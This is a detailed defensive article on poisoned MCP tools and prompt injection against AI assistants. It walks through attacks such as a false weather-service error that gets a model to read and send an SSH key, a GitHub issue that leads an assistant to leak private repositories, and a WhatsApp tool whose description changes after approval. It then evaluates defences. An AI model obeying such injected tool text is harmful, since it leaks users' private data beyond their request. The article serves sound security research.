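These results make "hidden instruction" a misleading name for the general problem. The name fits the calculator, whose description contained orders that Cursor didn't show the user. But the ContextLeak descriptions would look normal even in full view, because a description is supposed to list the inputs a tool needs. A legitimate weather tool's description, for example, lists a location as required. The malicious description differs only in requiring data that the tool doesn't need for the user's task. A reader would have to know what the tool does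 with the data to discover this, and if the tool runs on a remote server, only the server's operator knows for certain.

Automatic detectors had the same difficulty. Jia and colleagues tested four of them on 200 malicious and 200 ordinary tools, and the detectors missed 97 to 100 percent of the malicious ones. One of the four, MCPScan, was built specifically for MCP. The researchers attribute the failures to detectors looking for explicit malicious instructions, which these descriptions don't contain. The invented operating system in Trail of Bits' demonstration worked in a somewhat similar way, since the harm came from a false but plausible claim.

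### Who would read the full description

Invariant Labs proposed that clients show users a tool's complete description and mark the parts normally visible only to the model. Anyone who read the full description of either calculator would then have seen the hidden instructions. Invariant Labs also recommended pinning (see the case of tools that change after approval) and stricter boundaries between servers, and offered its own software for the latter.

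The display would have to match what the model receives, though. Rashidi tested eight ways of planting hostile text and found one that would be invisible on screen. It uses characters, originally meant for labelling languages, that ordinary fonts have no symbols for. The user would see only a short phrase about formatting code, while the model would also receive the hidden instruction after it. Rashidi simulated the screen by removing invisible characters, and did not test whether models obeyed the instruction. A simple fix is for the client to show a visible placeholder for each such character or reject the description.

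It is hard to get people to read tool descriptions. The servers in Zhao and colleagues' survey offered about nine tools each, so a user who connected five typical servers would have about 45 descriptions to check. Huang and colleagues found that Cline, for example, shows the descriptions on a settings page during setup, which is long before the harmful tool call.

People do examine some requests from an assistant. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. A plan concerns work that the user has just asked for and has opinions about. Users probably treat a page of notes on a weather tool's parameters more like a permission prompt and approve it with little scrutiny.

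Showing the full description is still worthwhile, because not everyone needs to read it. If a server sends everyone the same description, one programmer who notices something suspicious can warn all the server's other users. Companies can also check descriptions before their staff connect a server.

The operators of tool directories are the most obvious people to read descriptions for users. Anthropic rejects descriptions that interfere with other tools or contain hidden or encoded instructions. It first scans a server automatically, then lists it by default. Human reviewers test each tool only on servers that Anthropic selects for a "Verified" label, and they check whether the tool works, so a poisoned calculator that adds correctly could pass. Anthropic also lets Claude run tools without asking the user each time if the developer has labelled them as read-only. Servers that users connect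 from outside the directory don't go through this review.

Some directory rules also apply to the inputs that ContextLeak exploits. Anthropic's directory policy forbids software from collecting more of the conversation than it needs to function. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid tools from requesting the full conversation history "just in case", and forbid descriptions that manipulate how the model uses other plugins' tools. They also advise developers to get the location through the client instead of asking for a city, which leaves a weather tool with one fewer text field that could carry stolen data.

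A rule about a tool's inputs is easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative wording, because a reviewer can see a field for conversation history even when the justification sounds reasonable. An attacker could give the field a vaguer name, as Invariant Labs did with "sidenote", but a reviewer should still question why a calculator needs a text field.

The client can also check what the model is about to send. If the user named a landlord and the call is addressed to a stranger, the mismatch is visible without reading the weather tool's description. Dongol analyses a strict version in which the user approves the exact contents of a message and the system refuses to send anything else. That would stop the redirected email, provided the user looked at the address.

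ContextLeak is harder to stop this way. Jia and colleagues suggest checking arguments for private information, but they warn that tools often need some of it. A user planning a walk with an elderly parent would want the weather tool to know the date and the route. The check would have to allow those but block the parent's medical condition, which the user may have mentioned in the same sentence.

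## A weather service that returned a false error message

*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), a May 2025 post for the security company CyberArk, demonstrated a weather attack in which the tool's code and description were both clean. The hostile text came in an error message from the remote weather service that the tool consulted. When an attacker puts hostile text in a tool's description, a careful reader can find it before anyone asks a question, but reading this tool's description would not have revealed the attack.

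### The exchange, message by message

The tool had one input, a date. It sent the date to an outside weather service and returned whatever text came back. The assistant also had a tool for reading files, which came from a different server. The exchange went as follows:

1. The user asks about the weather on a certain day, and the model calls the weather tool with the date.
2. The tool's code forwards the date to the weather service, which checks whether the field contains anything else.
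3. It doesn't, so the service replies with an error. According to the message, the caller can get the weather only by adding the contents of the user's SSH private key after the date. The message also points to the file-reading function.
4. The tool returns this text as its output, and the client adds it to the model's context.
5. The model calls the file-reading tool and receives the key.
6. The model calls the weather tool again, with the date and the key in the same field.
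7. The service now has the key. It returns a temperature of 75°F, which the model reports to the user.

Kosman also built a simpler version around a calculator whose code contained the false error, so anyone reading the code could have found it. In the weather version, the false error exists only on a computer the attacker controls. Kosman adds that such a service could behave normally while a developer tests the tool and send the false error only when the traffic looks like real use.

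The person who wrote the weather tool could therefore be honest, though not very careful. The code accepted any text as a date. If it had checked that the field held only a month and a day, the key would have stayed on the user's computer. An attacker who controlled only the service could not have removed that check.

### Why the model complied

A model normally uses an error message to correct a failed call, and it had little reason to treat this one differently. The message came from the tool the model had just called, concerned that tool's input, and included a way to complete the user's request. After the retry returned a temperature, there was no remaining sign of a problem.

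Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, define an injection in *Beyond Instruction Override* as outside text that attempts to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. A weather service has authority over the format of its own inputs, so if it returns an error asking for the month before the day, the model should comply. The false error made sending a private key off the user's computer look like a matter of input format, though the service has no authority over that decision.

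Kosman doesn't name the model or give a success rate. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models obey errors of this kind. Its tests replaced the output of ordinary tools with a message that required a harmful action, such as shutting down a running program, before the model could get the result. They then checked whether the action had taken place. DeepSeek-V3.1 complied in 85 percent of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 in 66 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 percent and GPT-5 in 1 percent. All four models date from 2025 and now have successors.

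GPT-5 completed 84 percent of the users' tasks under attack, close to DeepSeek-V3.1's 86 percent, so a model can be good with tools without obeying every error message. But GPT-5 followed instructions hidden in tool descriptions 49 percent of the time.

### Hostile text in other parts of a definition

Kosman also tested whether hostile text works in parts of a tool definition other than the description. These tests used Cursor and a calculator with an extra "sidenote" parameter, like the one from Invariant Labs. Kosman altered the software that generates the definition so that it put the text in a different field each time.

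Cursor's checks interfered with two of the four attempts. When the instruction replaced the parameter's type (normally a word such as "integer"), Cursor rejected the tool as invalid and the attack failed. When the instruction was in the list of required parameters, the model tried to act on it, but Cursor refused the call because it included a parameter that the tool didn't have. Kosman warns that less strict clients might let either attempt through, since the MCP specification doesn't require such rigorous type checks.

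The other two attempts succeeded. In the first, Kosman added a field that isn't part of the standard format, and the model followed the instruction in it. The second contained no instruction. Its description was an ordinary phrase about adding two numbers, but one parameter's name described the contents of the user's SSH key, and the model fetched the key and filled it in.

The parameter-name result doesn't seem to be limited to Cursor. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave tools a parameter that the task didn't need, for information such as the language model's name. GPT-5, which almost never obeyed a false error, supplied the information in 99 percent of tests. A model's name is much less sensitive than a private key, so a model that supplies its name might well refuse Kosman's version.

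Kosman concludes that a scanner should read every field of a tool's definition as well as its source code. Such a scanner would have caught all four of these definitions, and probably the calculator with the false error in its code, but it would not have flagged the weather tool.

### An honest tool with a stranger's text

The weather service in Kosman's demonstration was hostile, and a user who found out could remove the tool. In the same month, Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which describes a case with no hostile tool to remove. It concerns the official server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code in collections called repositories. Some repositories are private, but anybody can file an "issue", usually a bug report, in a public one.

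The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. They filed an issue containing hidden instructions for the assistant on the public repository. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the game's open issues. The assistant read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

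Approval prompts might have exposed the theft, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The server worked as intended at every step. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing the server, and that whoever builds the assistant has to restrict what happens after it reads a stranger's text. Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, pointed out that GitHub's server by itself met all three conditions for data theft, because it gave access to private data, brought in hostile text and offered a way to publish.

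Suppose an honest weather service adds local reports from the public to its forecasts, and an attacker submits one about a fallen tree that also contains instructions for an AI assistant. When a user in the area asks about the roads, the tool returns the report along with the temperature. The instructions might be to look up when the user will be away from home.

The attacker would still need a way to receive that information. Kosman's service received the key because the retry went straight to it, whereas an honest weather company would not pass its users' data to the author of a report. But if the weather tool also lets users submit reports, the assistant could publish the dates in a new one, just as the GitHub assistant published a pull request. Otherwise the attacker has to rely on another of the user's tools, such as email. Hidden text can also cause harm other than theft. *MCPThreatHive*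 (2026) gives the example of a legitimate weather tool that returns hostile text, which a second legitimate tool then writes to the user's disk.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested hostile tools separately from honest tools with poisoned data. GPT-5 carried out the attacker's instructions in 30 percent of tests with honest tools and 1 percent of tests with false errors. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 40 percent and 66 percent. The honest-tool figures are rough, since those for all ten models are multiples of five percent, which suggests only about 20 trials each. Still, the results suggest that how well a model resists one kind of hostile output is a poor predictor of how well it resists the other.

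The distinction matters for defence because an honest developer can help. Google's guidance for WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools to assistants in the browser, includes a label for tools that return material from users or other outside sources. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* explains that developers can attach this label so that the assistant gives the output extra scrutiny. An honest weather company could label its local reports, but an assistant can't treat unlabelled output as safe, because a hostile company would leave the label off.

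Invariant Labs proposes a stricter rule for GitHub that lets an assistant open only one repository per session. This would have stopped the theft, because the assistant had already opened the public game's repository. It would also prevent a programmer from using the assistant to copy a fix from one project to another.

### Marking outside text as data

Spotlighting means marking outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Chrome for Developers describes two versions. In the first, the client puts special markers around the text. This adds little overhead, but Google considers it suitable only for low risks. In the second, which Google recommends for high risks, the client converts the text to Base64, an encoding that uses a small set of plain characters, and has the model decode it. This makes the text about a third longer. In both versions, the client's standing instructions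 have to explain the marking and forbid the model to obey anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting in 2024 on models of that time and cut attack success from over 50 percent to below 2 percent, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). But in more recent tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues on five models from 2025 and 2026, markers reduced attack success only from 17.0 to 15.6 percent on average.

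Part of the explanation is that the attacks were different. In these tests the attacker was a legitimate participant in the task, such as a buyer in a dispute over a damaged item, and every attack tampered with the task in progress instead of replacing it. One attack falsely stated that the system couldn't process a refund below a certain amount, a message similar in form to the weather service's false error. The researchers wrote up to six kinds of text for each case, all aimed at the same harmful result.

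Markers helped a little against plain requests for the attacker's result, which succeeded 12.7 percent of the time with markers and 15.0 percent without. They made no real difference against false statements about the current facts (18.9 percent with markers, 18.6 without). This makes sense, because a model can treat the marked text as data, as instructed, and still believe a false statement in it. Another possible reason is that models go by how text sounds more than by the markers around it, as Ye and colleagues found in their work on role confusion.

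More forceful warnings in the standing instructions can work better. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that work through a computer's command line. On a subset of tests where attacks had succeeded especially often, such warnings reduced the success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent. How much the warnings reduced task completion varied from model to model.

### Reading the output before the model does

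A client can also have a classifier, usually a smaller model, check each tool output before the assistant's model receives it. Google advises clients to return an error whenever the classifier finds an injection, so that the model sees the client's error message instead of the hostile one.

It is difficult to catch attacks without also blocking a large share of ordinary outputs. Existing classifiers reduced the attack success rate only to about 44 percent on the hard subset that Nguyen and colleagues used. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers being developed for chat safety, which prepares them poorly for hostile text inside files and program output.

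*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Max, the most recent of the three models tested. A false alarm here is a harmless task in which the defence intervened.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
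| None | 33.2% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Markers around outside text | 28.1% | 85.6% | 0% |
| User's request repeated | 29.8% | 87.6% | 0% |
| Classifier on tool output | 17.9% | 54.6% | 63.9% |
| Task Shield (checks each step against the request) | 5.7% | 76.3% | 12.4% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 80.4% | 4.1% |

The classifier roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but it interfered with almost two thirds of the harmless tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar but milder result with a classifier trained on risky exchanges between assistants and MCP tools. Across ten models, the average attack success rate fell from 40 to 29 percent, and the average task completion rate fell from 57 to 49 percent. The results were worse with GPT-5, where the classifier prevented about four attacks in every hundred but also stopped 14 tasks from being completed.

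Removing only the suspicious passage is less disruptive than rejecting the whole output. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested a filter that uses the assistant's own model to find and delete text that conflicts with the user's request. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 17.0 to 6.6 percent, and assistants completed 98 percent of harmless tasks. In the two models the researchers examined closely, the filter deleted part of a legitimate result in 1.1 to 4.8 percent of runs.

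The filter worked best on text that resembles an order. With it in place, plain requests for the attacker's result succeeded in 2.4 percent of tests, false statements about what the system could do in 3.9 percent, and false statements about current facts in 12.1 percent. The weather service's error is closest to the second kind. Such a filter would therefore have a fair chance of catching the request for a private key, but less chance of catching a local report containing a false fact that changes what the assistant does.

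### Letting only a number through

Markers and classifiers both depend on a model judging text correctly. A weather tool allows a simpler check, because the user mostly needs a temperature. If the client accepts only a number in the temperature field, a request for a private key can't get through it, however persuasive the wording.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* for tasks where the outside text is more complicated. They wanted a guarantee because defences that do well on fixed sets of attacks can fail against attackers who adapt. In their design, one model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools that matter. A second model acts for the user. It receives the first model's findings only as numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, none of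 which can express a new instruction.

The researchers built three assistants this way, and attack success fell to zero in all of them, but the effect on their normal work varied widely. A scheduling assistant running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, arranged meetings as reliably as before, since a proposed time fits easily into a list of time slots. A bug-fixing assistant running GPT-5.2 obeyed the attacker in 98.9 percent of tests without the defence and in none with it, but the share of bugs it fixed fell from 68.3 to 45.0 percent. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to bug reports, which describe problems in ordinary language that can't be reduced to a list of categories.

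Unlike a bug report, a forecast doesn't need free text. The developer could define fields for temperature, wind and chance of rain, and a short list of conditions such as "snow". Errors would also need a fixed list. If the only permitted errors were "date not recognised", "place not found" and "service unavailable", the model could still correct a badly written date, but Kosman's service could not have returned a request for a key. The model would lose the detailed explanations that help it recover from unusual failures, but this matters little for a weather tool.

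Local reports from the public are harder to reduce in this way, but Jacob and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their third assistant, which shopped online and had to take account of customer reviews. The reading model turned each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The assistant, also running GPT-4o, then bought the right product about as often as before. A weather client could similarly reduce each report to a type of hazard, a place and a time, although the user would then learn that a tree was down but not which lane was still open.

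Developers have to design these formats for each task, and most existing tools return free text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) avoids that work by having the model set the format itself. Before each call, the model states what data it expects, in what form and within what limits. A separate step then extracts only that data from the tool's output. For a weather call, the model might specify a temperature in degrees within a plausible range.

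Some tasks need a long piece of text, such as an email to summarise. For these, Yu and colleagues add a check that shows the text to the model and, if the model responds by calling a tool, has it remove the words that triggered the call. The combination kept average attack success below 1 percent on AgentDojo with three open models, although the models completed fewer tasks under attack than they did with some weaker defences. It doesn't offer the guarantee that Jacob and colleagues' design does, because a language model still reads the hostile text and selects what to extract.

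Neither method can detect a false number. A hostile service can return 75°F during a snowstorm, and a false chance of snow could lead an assistant to pay for an unneeded snowplough. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their guarantee.

### Unusual calls after an error

Even if the hostile text reaches the model, the client can stop the next call. Kosman advises developers to watch for unexpected calls immediately after an error and for outputs that contain requests for sensitive information. In the weather exchange, the warning sign was a request to read a private key after the forecast failed and before the second attempt. A legitimate retry would need at most a differently written date or a more precise place name.

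Kosman doesn't report how often such an alert would be wrong. False alarms should be rare for a weather tool but more common for a coding assistant, which routinely reads files after errors, often configuration files that contain access keys. The alert would have to take into account which tool had failed and what the user had asked for.

Some systems make that comparison with a second model, which Google's guidance calls a critic. Like the automated check in Claude Code, a critic usually judges the proposed call without seeing the outside text. Google uses both a critic and spotlighting for Gemini in Chrome. Task Shield, in the table above, also checks whether each step serves the user's request. It cut the attack success rate to 5.7 percent on Qwen3-Max, but raised a false alarm in about one in eight harmless tasks.

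AgentSentry tests more directly whether the tool's text caused the call. After a tool returns, it pauses before the next action, removes any passage that seems to direct the assistant, and has the model choose again with the same user request. If the model no longer proposes the call, the removed passage probably caused it, and the assistant continues from the cleaned output. In the weather exchange, without the demand for a key, the model would have had no reason to open the file.

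None of the 949 attacks on Qwen3-Max got past AgentSentry, and it intervened in four of 97 harmless tasks. However, its extra runs increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 seconds to 38. The system was also less reliable in longer tasks where the hostile text took effect only after several further steps. Of 96 such attacks, 11 succeeded, and it interrupted nine of 96 harmless tasks of the same length.

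## Tools that change after they are approved

A review of a tool covers only its definition and code at the time, and whoever runs the server can change both later. In April 2025 Invariant Labs described a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. The model then acts on text that nobody on the user's side has read. The company compared this to a known problem with public software directories, where someone uploads a harmless package and later adds harmful code.

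### An invoice checker with a new description

In June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team published a scenario showing how such a change could let someone steal from a company. A finance team builds an assistant to help its analysts with suppliers' invoices. The assistant can use the company's records of approved suppliers, Outlook email, and an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details against a reference database. The person responsible for the service approves the outside server, but nobody separately reviews its security.

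In the first phase, a developer publishes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description the model reads now tells it to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the call, supposedly for a fraud check. This instruction appears among what looks like formatting advice.

The second phase needs no action from the attacker. The assistant picks up the new description automatically, and the company hasn't set up its system to require a new approval when a description changes.

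Next, an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The model follows the new description and collects the invoices, which the analyst has permission to see. In the last phase, it sends the summary in an ordinary call to the bank-details tool. The server returns a plausible "validated" result and passes the invoices to the attacker, while the analyst sees a normal answer.

In Microsoft's account, the update changes only the tool's description, yet the model sends the summary in an additional parameter. A client that checks calls strictly, as Cursor did in one of Kosman's tests, would reject that parameter because the tool's definition doesn't include it. The attacker would then have to add the parameter to the definition or have the model put the summary in an existing text field.

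The scenario is an illustration, and Microsoft names no victim. It says only that the pattern reflects techniques disclosed by Invariant Labs and "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It doesn't say how many attacks there were, whether any succeeded, or whether they involved descriptions that changed after approval. In a closing note, Microsoft says it is not disclosing details of any specific affected organisation, so it is unclear whether there was one. Microsoft also recommends its own security products throughout the post. The post is reasonable evidence that attackers have tried poisoned descriptions on companies, but not that anyone has stolen invoices this way.

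### A "fact of the day" tool that redirected messages

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) had shown how a server can change a tool's description 14 months earlier. The researchers connected Cursor to a server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a server of their own with a tool that returned a random fact of the day. When their server first started, the tool's description was one harmless sentence. From the next launch on, the server supplied a different one, with a false rule that WhatsApp messages had to go to a certain phone number with the user's recent chats attached.

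When the user sent a message, Cursor's model followed the rule and sent the chats to the attacker's number. This worked only if the assistant had already loaded the chats. As in the company's earlier email experiment, the assistant never had to call the hostile tool.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed only a phone number for the recipient, and the message appeared to be just "Hi". The stolen chats were to the right, after a long run of spaces, and the dialog had no visible scrollbar.

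According to Invariant Labs, some clients showed users a tool's description at installation, but none told them about later changes. The company also notes that a server could show the hostile description only for a short time or only to certain users. An investigator who connected afterwards would find the harmless version.

### A package that copied email to an outsider

The best-documented real incident involved a change in code. In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp was available on npm, a public directory of JavaScript software. It let assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark had not published the package. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a developer had copied the company's official code and released it under the same name.

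Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every email. The security company Koi discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also records that the package became malicious in that version and leaked email by blind copy.

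The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. The email company Paubox reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total before it disappeared from npm.

Koi also describes a tool that earned people's trust over 15 clean versions. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, dates the package's upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. The download figures fit this shorter history, since 1,643 downloads at 1,500 a week would take about eight days. People probably trusted the package more because of Postmark's good name than because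 of its own record. The developer deleted it after Koi made contact, but that didn't remove it from computers where it was already installed.

In this attack, the model wrote a correct call and the package's code then added the extra recipient, so no prompt injection was involved. A model that ignored every hidden instruction would have sent the same emails, and an approval prompt would have shown the right address. The extra recipient was visible only in the code and in the records of sent email.

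In the WhatsApp attack, the tool's description changed, but the server's code could stay the same because it contained both descriptions from the start. A client that checked only for code changes would have missed the attack. Checking for description changes would have exposed it but not postmark-mcp, so a company that relies on outside tools needs both checks.

The client can't inspect a remote server's code. If the operator of Microsoft's imaginary invoice checker started selling the bank details that it legitimately receives, neither the tool's definition nor anything on the company's computers would change. *MCP-38* lists other such changes, including pointing a server's address to a machine the attacker controls and adding malicious code to another package that the server uses.

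### Rules in the MCP specification

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, marks requirements with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD". The table shows how its page on tools deals with trust, consent and change.

| Subject | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's claims about itself | Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Clients should make clear which tools the model can use |
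| Consent to a call | None | A person should always be able to refuse; clients should ask before sensitive operations and show what they will send |
| Changes to the tool list | Servers must return their current tools when a client asks | Servers that offer change notices should send them to clients that have subscribed |
| New consent after a change | None | None |

Developers use labels called annotations to declare, for example, that a tool only reads data. According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol, a client might skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only by a trusted server. A server that has gained a client's trust could therefore relabel a destructive tool as read-only and avoid the prompt. The page on tools doesn't cover how a client should decide which servers to trust, or when to reconsider.

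The Model Context Protocol's overview page, in a draft from June 2026, has stronger wording. It says that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and that they should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless the server is trusted. But "must" and "should" are in lower case here, and the same page says they have their formal meaning only in capitals. On a strict reading, a client can therefore ignore these principles and still comply with the specification.

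A client can subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed. The notice in the specification's example contains no details, so the client has to fetch the list again to see what changed. The client doesn't have to compare the new list with the old one or tell the user. *ChainWatch* (2026), a study of multi-step attacks, also concludes that clients have no built-in way to detect when a tool's definition changes after approval.

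*Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) also found that a software kit for building MCP programs didn't implement change notices, so neither the client nor the model would learn that someone had altered a tool's description. Adding the notices would help users keep up with changes on honest servers, but it would do little against a hostile server because its operator could choose not to send them.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is stricter about installing servers. A client that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the user the exact, full command it will run and get their approval. But the guide has no section on poisoned or changed descriptions, and the installation rule doesn't cover later updates, since a command that runs the newest version of a package looks the same before and after a malicious release.

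### Fingerprinting an approved definition

Pinning is a way for a client to detect changes without relying on the server to report them. Suppose a user approves a weather tool whose description is one sentence about getting the current weather, and whose only parameter is a location. The client then works as follows:

1. It runs the whole definition through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and changing even one letter produces a very different one. Say the code begins 7c41. The client stores it with the approval.
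2. The next day, the client fetches the tool list and repeats the calculation. The code still begins 7c41, so the client passes the definition to the model without interrupting the user.
3. A month later, the server adds a sentence about sending all email through a relay. The code now begins b20e. The client keeps the new definition from the model, shows the user what has changed and asks for a new approval.

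The comparison has to happen before the model reads the definition. It also has to cover every field, because Kosman's instructions worked in fields other than the description, and changing an annotation could remove an approval prompt.

The usual advice is to compare tools with their approved versions at each connection, but "each connection" is less precise under the July 2026 specification. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the new version removed sessions and the opening exchange between client and server. Clients should therefore compare whenever they fetch the tool list. The new version also requires servers to state how long a client may reuse a stored list, but this doesn't replace pinning, because a client without pinning will fetch the new list when the time runs out and use whatever it contains.

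Pinning would have worked well against the WhatsApp tool, since the user would have seen its description change from a sentence about random facts to a long passage about messages. In the invoice scenario, the request for approval should go to the person who approved the server, not to the analyst, who only wants to know about a supplier. Microsoft recommends that companies name an owner for every outside server and review changes to descriptions as strictly as changes to the assistant's standing instructions.

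The main practical problem with pinning is that honest developers also revise their tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry, a directory from which clients can install servers. Between versions, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6 percent, something such as the description had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The registry describes whole servers and doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often pinning would raise an alert. If tool definitions change as often, most alerts will concern harmless edits, and people who already approve nearly every call may approve these changes too.

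A client could reduce the number of alerts by asking only about serious changes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a design for a checkpoint between assistants and servers, compares tools with a stored baseline and grades changes by severity. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its severity, because replacing one email address with another changes only a few characters and could redirect every message.

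Pinning can't protect against a tool that is hostile from the start. The client would store the fingerprint of the poisoned description, and every later check would match it. Both of Invariant Labs' calculators would pass. postmark-mcp would also pass if the client fingerprinted only the definition. For this reason, a company should also fix the version of any package it installs and check the code before upgrading.

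Pinning also doesn't cover tool output, which changes from call to call. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs used no hostile server and instead sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions for the assistant. Cursor's model read the message while listing recent chats, then leaked the user's contacts. The researchers had to disguise the text as part of the WhatsApp server's own data, and found this attack slightly harder than poisoning a tool description. The WhatsApp server's definition never changed, so its fingerprint would have matched.

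### Scanning definitions

A scanner checks the definition itself for signs of an attack, so in principle it can catch a tool that is malicious from the start. *MCP-DPT* describes several scanners. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan combines scanning with pinning and a check against a list of trusted tools. Cisco's MCP Scanner combines fixed rules with an analysis of meaning.

Scanners have performed poorly in tests. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner, using its ten sets of fixed rules and no language model, on 1,907 sessions in which an assistant used MCP tools. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners for "skills", which are packages that add abilities to an assistant and present a similar problem. The paper also trained a simple classifier on the words in skills and tested it on skills from unfamiliar sources.

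| Scanner | Material | Hostile cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scanner, fixed rules | MCP sessions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Cisco's scanner for skills | Skills | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | Skills | 0% | 0.55% |
| SkillFortify | Skills | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Classifier trained on words | Skills | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Cisco's MCP scanner flagged hostile sessions about as often as others, so its alarms in this test didn't help tell them apart. The trained classifier caught nearly everything but also flagged most of the harmless skills.

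False alarms matter even more in practice, because hostile tools are probably rare. Suppose a directory has 10,000 tools, ten of them hostile. A scanner with the trained classifier's error rates would flag nine or ten of those and more than 6,200 harmless tools. *MalTool* (2026) reports that two authors inspected 200 randomly chosen tools that a combination of scanners had flagged in a collection of ordinary tools, and found no explicitly malicious behaviour in any of them.

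*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* gives two reasons for Cisco's low score. Fixed rules miss instructions that an attacker has rephrased, and a scanner that reads only tool definitions can't detect a change in the code. Descriptions like ContextLeak's contain nothing that fixed rules would match.

Scanners can also raise false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which looks for exploitable flaws in servers' code, found that the language model in Cisco's scanner labelled honest tools unsafe because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions. An instruction about another tool isn't proof of an attack either. Li and Gao identified six suspicious descriptions in one public directory. One included an instruction to finish the current task and then call a tool that marks an email as handled, which could be an attempt to manipulate the assistant or an ordinary office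 routine.

Reading the code gives better results for some problems. VIPER-MCP analyzes the code and tests the running server. It raised no false alarms on servers without known flaws and missed 7.7 percent of the flawed ones, while Cisco's scanner and another one missed more than 60 percent. But VIPER-MCP looks for mistakes that let an attacker misuse an honest server, and a poisoned description can work without such a mistake. VIPER-MCP also needs the code, which the operator of a remote server may not share.

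Scanning and pinning are more useful together, because the scanner can then examine only the difference between two versions. It has less text to judge and can check whether the change makes sense for that tool. Koi reports that its software flagged postmark-mcp because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions. Koi sells this software and gives no false-alarm rate, but a new blind-copy address is easier to notice in a list of changes than among hundreds of lines of email code. An attacker could respond by spreading the change over several releases, so the client should also compare each version with the last one that somebody reviewed in full.

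### Lists of approved servers, signatures and registries

Microsoft recommends that every company keep an allowlist, a list of servers that an assistant may use. It prevents employees from connecting an unknown weather server on their own. But the server in Microsoft's scenario was already on the list when its description changed. An entry protects against later changes only if it includes a fingerprint or a fixed version.

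The entry also has to identify the right server. MCP servers normally report their own name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't verify these and that clients should not rely on them for security decisions. An allowlist that contained only the name "postmark-mcp" would have admitted the copy. The list should also include the publisher of a local package or the web address of a remote server. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their name in the registry. Most may only have changed hosting companies, but a client that checked only the registry name would have connected to the new host without detecting the change.

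A publisher signs a release by applying a secret key to the package's fingerprint, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. Clients would have rejected the copy if they had required Postmark's own signature, but not if they had accepted any valid signature.

The signed tool definitions proposed in ETDI would extend this protection to remote servers. Someone who broke into a weather company's server could change a tool's description but could not sign the new version without the company's key. In Microsoft's scenario, though, one of the server's developers makes the change in an update, and that developer might well have access to the key.

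A registry could enforce such checks for everyone, but Kraishan says the MCP ecosystem largely lacks signing, proof of a package's origin and automatic malware review. Checking the source code isn't always possible either. Of the 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, about a fifth had no usable link to code on GitHub, and another 2,548 linked to code that was no longer there. Even a working link doesn't prove that the published package contains the same code, and anyone who read Postmark's official code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

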